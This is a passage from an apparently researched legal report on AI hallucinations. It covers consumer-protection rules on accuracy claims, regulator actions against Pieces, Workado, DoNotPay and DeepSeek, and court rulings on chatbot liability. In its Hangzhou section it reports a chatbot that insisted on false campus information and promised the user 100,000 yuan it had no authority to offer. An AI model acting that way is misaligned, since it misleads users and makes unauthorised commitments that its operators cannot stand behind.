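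An advertiser also needs evidence before it makes a factual claim, a requirement called *substantiation*. The FTC reasons that a factual claim implies a reasonable basis for it, so a guessed figure is deceptive even if an audit later confirms it. How much evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do and how much testing would cost. An advertiser that writes "tests show" must have those tests. *Puffery*, praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, needs no evidence, so the shop can call its assistant "brilliant" without auditing it.

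The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar test. A trader may not mislead the average consumer, by a statement or by leaving out important information, in a way likely to change the consumer's decision. A true statement can break the rule if its presentation misleads. Courts and regulators can ask the trader for evidence of a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader has none. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps much the same test, and since April 2025 the UK's competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. These EU and UK rules protect only consumers, so merchants who buy a service for their business have to rely on separate rules about misleading advertising.

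### Pieces Technologies

The best-known case about a stated error rate for generative AI concerns Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment. In August 2023, the company announced that the software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, and that it guaranteed its low rate by contract (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It didn't define "severe" in the announcement. It attributed the result partly to human supervision, so the figure may describe summaries that people had already corrected.

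Pieces later advertised an error rate a hundred times lower. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that the company's marketing put severe hallucinations at "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000", which are the same rate. The 2023 announcement had said "<.001" without a percent sign, which is 1 in 1,000. Pieces had described its error rate as "improving rapidly", so the lower figure may reflect real progress, but a hospital comparing the two documents could easily miss the difference. By September 2024 the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. In that many summaries, the older rate would allow up to about 5,400 severe errors, and the newer one about 54.

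The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated the company under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending the company patient data in real time. The two sides negotiated an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a form of settlement, and filed it for court approval in late August 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024). Paxton announced it on 18 September.

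For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric about its generative AI's output, it must either clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The settlement also bans misleading statements about accuracy, testing and monitoring. Pieces must tell customers about the data or models used in training, the product's intended purpose, and any known or reasonably knowable limitations, including the risk that a wrong summary injures a patient.

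Pieces paid no fine and denied wrongdoing. In a statement reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the settlement. It pointed out that the settlement doesn't mention the safety of its products, and that the attorney general can rescind the agreement after one year if the company asks.

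The Texas Attorney General announced in a press release that the investigation had "found that Pieces made deceptive claims", but the settlement's wording, quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, was only that the claims "may have violated" the law. No court decided whether the advertised rate was false, and the settlement did not establish the true rate or any harm to a patient. Pieces did not publish a test large enough to support the rate of 1 in 100,000, which would have required about 300,000 checked summaries without a severe error.

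Pieces also argued that the industry has no common scale for the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries, so it had spent years developing its own. That is a fair reason to create a scale, but it also makes explaining the scale more necessary. A doctor might consider a wrong drug dose severe and a wrong admission date trivial, but can't know whether Pieces agrees without seeing how it defines "severe".

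Other vendors have made such definitions public. Abridge, which sells AI-written clinical notes, published its internal guidelines for classifying unsupported claims. Reviewers place each claim in one of five categories, from directly supported by the transcript to contradicted by it, and rate unsupported claims as major, moderate or minimal. *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2024) was written entirely by people who worked at another vendor, Tortus AI. Clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences for the study, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Because these rates include minor errors, they show how much counting only "severe" errors can lower a reported rate, but not that the Pieces figure was wrong.

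### Workado and DoNotPay

The FTC's case against Workado concerned a product that is much easier to check for accuracy than a hospital summary. Workado sold a detector that classified text as written by a person or by AI, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC (2025) described the claim as covering all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In its complaint, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Tossing a coin would classify about 50% of texts correctly.

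The company told customers it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, its model was trained to work well only on academic writing. A detector could be right about 98% of student essays and still be almost useless to someone checking product reviews. An advertiser therefore needs evidence that its accuracy figure holds for the kind of use it is advertising.

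The final order of August 2025 forbids Workado from advertising the detector's accuracy without what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence", which the company must also keep. It is less clear how much testing would be enough. According to Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standards for AI performance claims are still developing, though companies will probably need information about both the training and the testing of the model.

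A company can make an accuracy claim without using a number. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which wrote legal documents and letters. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and that it had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal output. The final order of February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service matches a professional.

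The same reasoning would apply if the shop advertised that its assistant was "as reliable as our best staff". Customers would reasonably take this as a comparison, even though it sounds more like a boast than a statistic. To support it, the shop would have to give staff and the assistant the same questions and have reviewers mark the replies without knowing who wrote them.

The FTC has continued to bring cases about AI products that don't do what their sellers promise. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The case was about whether the service existed as advertised, not about its error rate. But marketing services are generally sold to businesses, which suggests that Section 5 doesn't protect only households.

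### The FTC's 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI accuracy that treats hallucinations differently from deliberate changes to a system's output. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC does not consider hallucinations caused by technological limits deceptive in themselves, but a company may still deceive customers if it misstates how likely or frequent they are. By this reasoning, the shop's 2,600 wrong replies a month would not in themselves break Section 5, but the claim "our assistant is almost never wrong" might.

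The proposal mainly concerns companies that steer a system towards a goal that users did not ask for and would not expect. The FTC focuses mainly on political bias, and it argues that federal law may override state laws that require companies to alter truthful output. The principle could also apply to a customer support assistant. If a shop told its assistant to discourage returns by quoting a shorter deadline than the policy allows, the false answers would be deliberate, and a warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not disclose that.

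A company can avoid deceiving users by disclosing such a goal, but the FTC wants the disclosure to change what users expect. A sentence in the terms of use may not be enough, nor may a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The FTC supports this position with an estimate that consumers accept AI output without further checking more than 90% of the time.

The distinction between technical limits and design choices is less clear than the proposal implies. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) points out that developers choose when a model should guess or admit uncertainty, so the model's hallucination rate partly reflects their decisions. The law firm also argues that many requests have no single best answer for a company to depart from. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) objected that "accuracy" has no clear definition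 for language models.

A deployer might lower a model's reasoning setting to save money. In its proposal, the FTC accepts that companies have limited resources, so doing this is unlikely to be deceptive by itself. It would be deceptive to keep advertising the error rate measured at the more expensive setting.

ZwillGen would rather have the FTC rely on substantiation, which means checking whether a company's evidence supports what it claimed. This is the better approach for a stated error rate because a regulator can compare "1.8% of replies" with the shop's sample without deciding what the ideal reply would have been. However, substantiation can't deal with every hidden instruction, because a company may make no claim about its returns advice for the FTC to check.

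The FTC voted 2–0 to request public comments by 31 July (FTC, 2026). Even a final policy statement would describe how the FTC intends to enforce existing law, not create new law. In the meantime, state attorneys general can enforce their own states' consumer laws, as Texas did against Pieces and other states did when they sued OpenAI in 2026.

### Italy's cases about warnings

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, has brought cases against companies for saying too little about errors. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could produce false information. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on “Hallucinations”*, the authority suspected a breach of the Italian Consumer Code's articles on unfair and misleading practices. GALA's *Transparency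 of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that DeepSeek had shown only a generic notice about using an AI system.

The AGCM accepted DeepSeek's commitments in a decision of 16 December 2025, which became public in January. On 30 April 2026 it announced the results of that case and two similar ones, against the French developer Mistral and the Turkish company behind Nova AI. All three companies promised clearer information about hallucinations. The AGCM did not find that any of them had broken the law, and PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) confirms that the AGCM imposed no fines.

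The companies put permanent warnings in Italian below their chat windows, with links to more information, and expanded the information people see before registering or paying. According to GRC Report's *Italy Presses AI Firms to Put “Hallucination” Risks Front & Center*, DeepSeek also agreed to invest in technology that reduces hallucinations, and Nova AI agreed to make clear that it is only an interface to other companies' models. Without that disclosure, a customer might think Nova AI had trained and tested the model itself.

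Telling people before they pay is an improvement, since a warning in the chat window comes too late to affect the purchase. But the experiments described earlier give little reason to expect a permanent line of text to help users identify wrong answers. The published commitments cover warning users that errors happen but not telling them how often, so DeepSeek could meet the warning commitment with an error rate of one in 20 replies or one in 2,000.

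The cases show that an EU regulator may treat silence about hallucinations as a misleading omission, so the shop would take a risk in Italy if it put its assistant online with no warning, even if it never made a claim about accuracy. Because the cases ended in commitments, they don't establish that a generic notice is illegal.

### Where the law requires an accuracy figure

The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include many tools for recruitment, credit scoring and education. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy.

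Suppose a provider sells software that ranks job applicants and writes a paragraph about each. It might declare that 3% of the paragraphs in its test contained a false statement about the applicant's experience, and warn that the rate was higher for CVs translated from another language. It would need a separate measure for the ranking, because the software could rank the best applicant last even if every paragraph were true. The instructions containing the error rate go to the employer that uses the software, so an applicant may never see it.

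The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for all high-risk systems. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the technology. The shop's support assistant would not normally be high-risk, so the shop has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system but doesn't have to tell them how often it is wrong.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The EU's 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. One of the main reasons was that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for finishing the technical standards. Providers that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Without one,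 each provider has to choose its own metric and defend the choice.

Medical device law controls performance claims more closely. In the US, a device is illegally "misbranded" if its labelling is false or misleading. The EU's Medical Device Regulation bans labels, instructions and advertising that mislead users about a device's performance or suggest uses outside the device's stated purpose. These rules apply only if the software counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A program that turns a doctor's dictation into notes may fall outside them, but if its maker advertises that it also spots missed diagnoses, the maker may need to prove this to a regulator before selling it.

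Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2025 recommended reporting the performance of AI devices with confidence intervals and separately for relevant groups of patients. That works well for a tool that marks fractures on X-rays, because each fracture is either found or missed. But a generated report can describe a fracture correctly, put it in the wrong arm and leave out a second one. The FDA's advisers discussed this problem at a meeting on generative devices in November 2024, including the fact that the same input can produce different outputs. A single accuracy figure for a generative device would have to come with a list of the faults the maker counted.

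### Evidence for the shop's claims

The shop's October audit of 600 replies found an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0% to 3.5%. Whether that is enough evidence depends on the wording of the advertisement:

| Claim | Does the audit support it? | What the shop would need |
|---|---|---|
| "In October, reviewers found no error in 98% of 600 randomly chosen replies." | Yes | A definition of "error" next to the figure |
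| "At least 98% of replies are correct." | No, since the true figure could be 96.5% | A sample whose whole interval is at or above 98% |
| "98% accurate for any online shop." | No, since the audit covered one shop | Tests on other shops' questions and policies |
| "As accurate as a trained support agent." | No, since nobody tested the agents | A blind comparison on the same questions |
| "Fewer than 1 serious error in 100,000 replies." | No, since 600 replies are far too few | About 300,000 checked replies without a serious error, and a definition of "serious" |

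The shop should keep the sampled replies, the reviewers' verdicts and the written definition for as long as it uses the claim. If a regulator asks how it arrived at 98%, the shop will need these records, not just the final percentage.

A disclosure can't correct a misleading headline. If a shop puts "98% ACCURATE" across the top of a page and explains in a footnote that the figure excludes questions about faulty goods, many readers will never learn of the exclusion. The shop can avoid the problem by writing "98% accurate on routine questions" in the headline.

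### Does the law reward silence?

A lawyer could read these cases and advise a company never to publish an error rate. Pieces and Workado both drew attention by publishing a precise figure, while a competitor that called its product "remarkably smart" would have given a regulator little to test. Publishing an honest figure can also lose sales, since merchants who read that "about 1 in 40 replies was wrong" may prefer an assistant that is wrong twice as often but has no published rate.

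However, the cases don't show that regulators punish careful measurement. The FTC alleged that Workado's product performed far below its advertised accuracy, and that DoNotPay hadn't tested its central claim. Texas let Pieces keep advertising its metrics if it explained them or had an auditor support them. None of these companies faced action because its error rate rose slightly the month after it published a clear definition, a random sample and an interval. A company that publishes a dated audit in full takes much less legal risk than one that advertises "98% accurate" without explanation.

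Publishing no error rate also carries legal risk, because US law covers misleading omissions as well as false statements. The Italian authority acted because it thought DeepSeek had told users too little. Suppose the shop's audit shows that 11% of replies about faulty goods are wrong, and the shop invites customers to "get the right answer on any return in seconds". The shop has left out the error rate, which a customer with a broken $200 coffee machine would want to know.

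The objection is still partly right. A US company that makes only vague claims and gives a general warning will seldom have to reveal its error rate, even if it has measured one. The rules do more to stop companies from publishing false figures than to make them publish true ones. The AI Act will require companies to declare some figures, but only for high-risk systems and mostly to the businesses that buy them.

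Lawmakers could encourage companies to publish error rates by protecting those that report an audited rate in good faith and later turn out to be slightly wrong. The rule would have to specify what counts as an error and how to draw the sample. Otherwise a company could choose the most flattering definition and claim the same protection as one that reported its errors in full.

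## Who is liable when the output is wrong, and do warnings help?

People harmed by a wrong answer can sue without waiting for a regulator. Courts in Canada, the US, China and Germany have decided such cases. The companies behind the AI won some and lost others. Those that lost had often argued that the user should have known better than to rely on the answer.

### Air Canada's refund policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Air Canada doesn't give this discount after a trip, and the chatbot linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week, and argued with the airline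 for months.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The legal theory was *negligent misrepresentation*, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

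The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The decision doesn't mention any warning about the chatbot's accuracy. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a disclaimer in the contract could have protected it.

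Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The award seems to be $10 too low because the tribunal rejected Moffatt's correct total for the two tickets and then added up the prices incorrectly itself.

Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts. The chatbot may not have used generative AI, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT launched, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. If the shop's assistant gives a customer the wrong return deadline and the shop then refuses to take back the headphones, the customer has a claim much like Moffatt's.

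### A journalist who didn't believe ChatGPT

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, who sued OpenAI in Georgia for defamation.

Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that he was on the foundation's board and knew that chatbots make things up. He had also received messages from ChatGPT saying that it couldn't open the link he gave it and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

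In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of fact. The judge relied on his own doubts and on the warnings. According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), she wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information.
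2. OpenAI was not at fault. The ABA Journal reports that the judge found neither negligence nor *actual malice*, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently, and the warnings counted as part of OpenAI's care.
3. Walters could not recover damages. He accepted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing.

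The first ground might not protect OpenAI if a reader knew nothing about the lawsuit and believed the accusation. The second would help OpenAI more. Walters argued that releasing a system known to invent statements about people was careless in itself, but the judge answered that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. Her answer is consistent with negligence law, but if every developer's model invents accusations, comparing developers will never show that any of them was careless.

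The third ground would not stop a suit by a business that can prove it lost customers. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says it lost contracts. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI-generated statements about an attorney general's lawsuit. PPC Land reports that no such attorney general's lawsuit existed.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes the case of a Chinese man surnamed Liang, who was using a chatbot in June 2025 to research universities for his sibling's application. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus and insisted on it when he objected. It then offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information was wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

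The court dismissed Liang's claim in December 2025. It has not published the judgment, but a law firm's account in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) gives the court's reasons. The chatbot's promise did not bind the developer, because an AI system is not a legal person and can't make a commitment of its own. The developer had not made the commitment either, since it had not set up the chatbot to offer compensation. Liang also could not reasonably have relied on such an offer from a chatbot whose output is inherently uncertain.

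This reasoning would protect the shop less than it protected the developer. The shop deliberately lets its assistant start returns and issue refunds, so a customer who is promised a $40 refund has good reason to think the shop will honor it.

Liang also claimed compensation for the false information itself. Chinese law makes the producer of a defective product liable without fault, but the court classified the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault. The court did so partly because generative AI has no standard, stable quality measures that anyone could inspect, and because it feared that liability without fault would hold back innovation.

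The court then asked whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It held that the law requires developers to work on accuracy but not to guarantee it, and that no company could check every answer a general chatbot gives. Two things counted in the developer's favour:

- **Warnings.** The developer had placed clear notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. For professional questions that affect someone's safety or property, the court expects an additional warning at the appropriate point in the conversation.
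- **Safeguards.** The developer had completed the required security assessment and showed that it used several layers of protection. The court expects a service to be about as reliable as the market average, and more reliable than that in fields such as healthcare.

The market-average test is hard to apply because, as the court itself found, there is no standard way to measure quality. A court is likely to examine which techniques a company used rather than how often its chatbot was wrong.

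A second Chinese case had the opposite outcome. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court held a provider responsible for false information that damaged someone's reputation, but did not impose strict liability. This may be the dispute described in OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), in which a court ordered Baidu to apologise after its AI answers falsely stated that a lawyer had a criminal conviction. Liang knew that the answer he received was wrong and had lost nothing, whereas people who look up a lawyer usually cannot tell that a conviction is invented.

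### Google's own words

On 20 January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name plus the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It described the company as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam, and advised readers what to do. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the company's name. The overview had confused the publisher with unrelated firms, and the first source it cited did not mention the publisher.

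The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter on 2 February and again through Google's online form. Eight days later, a search still produced similar text. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of the injunction they asked for (case 26 O 869/26). Google may not repeat certain specific claims, and each violation can cost it up to €250,000.

The publishers did not have to prove fault, because under German law a court can order whoever caused this kind of harm to stop, however careful they were. The main dispute was whether Google had made the statements itself. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has ruled that a search engine that only lists other people's pages only has to act once it learns of an obvious violation. The Munich court declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews, which summarise and evaluate the results in new wording. Above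 all, this overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made, so the publishers could not have sued the owners of those pages over them.

The court accepted that users might know not to trust AI blindly, as Google argued, but held that this made no difference, because the chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse the person who made it. Under German press law, a newspaper publisher is likewise liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview's heading identified it as AI-written, but the court found no hint there that the content might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone regarded it as unreliable and had to check every link.

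Google also could not rely on how often its overviews are right, because an injunction concerns particular sentences, and those were false. Google told The Decoder, for *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate, and the Oumi test described earlier found correct answers in 91%. Google had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, it offered customer reviews, which the court found insufficient because they mostly complained about poor service.

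The order is only interim. The court decided quickly, on documents and sworn statements, and awarded no damages. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No appeal ruling had been reported by early December. In Germany, interim cases can't go beyond the regional appeal court, so the Federal Court of Justice could rule on this dispute only if one side started full proceedings.

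### Do the differences explain the results?

| | Moffatt | Walters | Hangzhou | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who complained | The user | A third party | The user | Third parties |
| Whose product | An airline's support chatbot | A developer's general chatbot | A developer's general chatbot | A search company's summaries |
| Warning | None mentioned, but a link to the correct rule | General warnings, and specific ones about the link and the training data | General notices in several places | An AI label, but nothing about reliability |
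| Was fault required? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the complainant win? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

One user and one third party won, and one of each lost, so that distinction doesn't explain the results. The fault requirement explains part of the Munich result, since the publishers would have had a harder case if they had asked for damages. But Moffatt had to prove fault and still won. The type of product doesn't explain the results either. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares, while Google's summaries, like the other two chatbots, cover almost any subject.

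The two companies that gave clear warnings won, and the other two lost. But the results also match the harm. Moffatt had lost money and the publishers faced continuing damage to their reputation, while Walters and Liang had lost nothing. Four rulings aren't enough to tell whether the warnings or the harm mattered more, but several other German cases help.

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic clinic over false answers from its chatbot. A consumer association had asked the chatbot whether the clinic's directors, who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic surgery. It falsely said they were and offered to book an appointment. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had trained it only on correct texts from the clinic's website, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. The association won on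 every claim without having to show that any patient had been misled. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool under the clinic's control, citing how easily the clinic had stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding a new instruction and a keyword filter.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The clinic in the Hamm case can still appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may then issue its first ruling on the question.

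Operators of general chatbots can also lose in court. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok liable for the chatbot's false statement that a German association received government money, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). Grok's statement was public on the social network X, whereas only Riehl had seen ChatGPT's accusation against Walters.

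Google won a Berlin case four days after losing in Munich. A perfume company had complained that AI answers named its brands while pointing users to cheap imitations. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the Berlin court saw the answers as search results, not as Google's own advertising, partly because each statement had a link and matched the linked page. The court's view of what users understand therefore helped Google in this case. The two cases involved different laws, since Berlin's was mainly about trademarks.

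Warnings seem to help when liability depends on whether someone reasonably believed the output or whether the company took reasonable care. Both questions came up in the Georgia and Hangzhou cases. A warning does little when a third party only wants to stop a false statement, because the statement can damage a reputation even if some readers doubt it. This explanation is tentative because it rests on a handful of rulings from four legal systems, and several of the rulings could still be overturned.

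Moffatt's case depended on reasonable reliance, so a warning might have helped Air Canada. "This chatbot can make mistakes" would probably not have been enough, because Rivers saw no reason for customers to double-check the airline's own website. "We never refund bereavement fares after travel", displayed above the chat, would have had a much better chance, because nobody could reasonably have relied on the opposite answer. The shop could likewise show each customer's actual return deadline next to the chat window. That would help customers and protect the shop in court, because customers would have no good reason to rely on a wrong date from the chatbot.

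The Munich court did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publishers had already complained twice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this part of the ruling may affect search companies more than the finding that the words were Google's own. A company that receives a complaint may have to compare the answer with its sources, even if the error isn't obvious. For the shop, this would mean giving staff a way to look up the disputed reply and correct it within days.

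### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) imposes strict liability for some of the harm that software causes. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under a directive from 1985. An AI system already in use can come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially.

The directive classifies software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on someone else's computers, which is the opposite of the Hangzhou court's classification. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technical details make this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. It can also order the company to disclose evidence, which for the shop could include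 its monthly audits.

A company can't exclude this liability by contract, including through its terms of use. Warnings can affect what safety people are entitled to expect, but according to the directive's introductory text, they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by listing everything that might go wrong.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss. For the shop, that makes a large difference:

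| What the assistant does | Damage | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong return deadline | The customer loses a $200 refund | No |
| Tells a customer that a kettle with a damaged cord is safe | A fire destroys the customer's kitchen | Possibly |
| Gives the same advice about an office kettle | The fire destroys only office equipment | No |

The directive would therefore not help a claim like Moffatt's or a claim for damage to reputation, and both would still depend on national law. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

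The kitchen fire is only "possibly" covered, partly because the directive treats software as a product but excludes information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that a chatbot's answer is also information. The customer could reply that software is defective if it produces dangerous advice, as a navigation system would be if it sent drivers onto a railway line. I think the customer has the better argument, because the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice, while the chatbot generates its own. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

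One wrong answer also doesn't prove a defect. The test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody has settled how often a support assistant may give dangerous advice. The shop itself might face a defect claim, because a business that markets a product under its own name counts as its manufacturer. The developer could also be liable as the maker of a defective component.

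### Is the assistant the deployer's agent?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI system as an agent of the organisation that deploys it. In law, an *agent* is someone who acts on another's behalf. If an employee at a shop counter promises a customer a refund, the shop usually has to honour the promise, even if the employee misunderstood the policy. On this view, replacing the employee with software should not leave the customer worse off. The shop chose the software, saves money by using it and can restrict what it does, while the customer can do none of these things.

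By the same argument, a company shouldn't escape liability just because nobody there intended the answer. Employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes, even though they don't intend those either. If they could avoid paying by using software, they would have a reason to replace careful staff with an error-prone assistant.

The Hangzhou court took the opposite view and held that the chatbot was not the developer's agent, representative or messenger. Traditional agency law supports this holding, because an agent must be able to agree to act for the principal and to owe the principal duties, which software can't do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

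A deployer does not escape liability by calling its assistant a tool. Rivers treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website, the Hamm court called the clinic's chatbot a technical means, and both companies lost. The tool theory may even be stricter than treating the assistant as an agent, because employers can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted far outside the job. A deployer that called its assistant an agent might try the same defence whenever the assistant did something bizarre.

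A more practical objection is that making companies answer for every output would expand their liability too far. Grünecker argues this about search engines, whose AI summaries depend on what users type and what other websites contain, and warns that companies might respond by blocking too much. The concern is reasonable for a service that answers questions about anything, but much weaker for the shop, whose assistant mostly answers questions about the shop's products and policies.

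Agency would not settle every case either, because it determines who is responsible for a statement, not whether the statement was unlawful. OpenAI never claimed that ChatGPT was responsible for its own words, so treating ChatGPT as its agent would not have helped Walters. If an AI personal assistant shops on a customer's behalf, the principal might also be the customer, who would then be bound by the assistant's mistaken orders.

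Agency law is most useful for deciding what an assistant can promise. A principal is bound by an agent's promise if the principal led others to reasonably believe that the agent had authority to make it, even if the principal had secretly limited that authority. Suppose the shop's assistant can approve refunds of up to $200 but offers a customer a full $300 refund for a broken coffee machine. A customer who has seen the assistant issue refunds before has no reason to suspect a limit, so under agency law the shop would probably have to pay. The shop could avoid this by stating in the chat window that staff must confirm any refund above $200.

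## Do executives' statements about reliability and risk mislead users?

Executives' statements about an AI product also affect how much people trust it. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the company's podcast that AI "should be the tech that you don't trust that much". Seven weeks later he launched GPT-5 and compared it to a team of experts with doctorates. He has also warned since before OpenAI existed that AI could wipe out humanity. Praise, caution and talk of catastrophe can each mislead users about how often a chatbot errs, for different reasons.

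### Praise and forecasts

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Altman quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". At launch, OpenAI measured a major incorrect claim in 11.6% of the main model's replies. If those errors were independent, someone who asked ten questions would have a 71% chance of getting at least one such reply. Human experts also make mistakes, but good ones usually know which questions fall outside their field. People who hear a chatbot described as an expert may expect the same of it.

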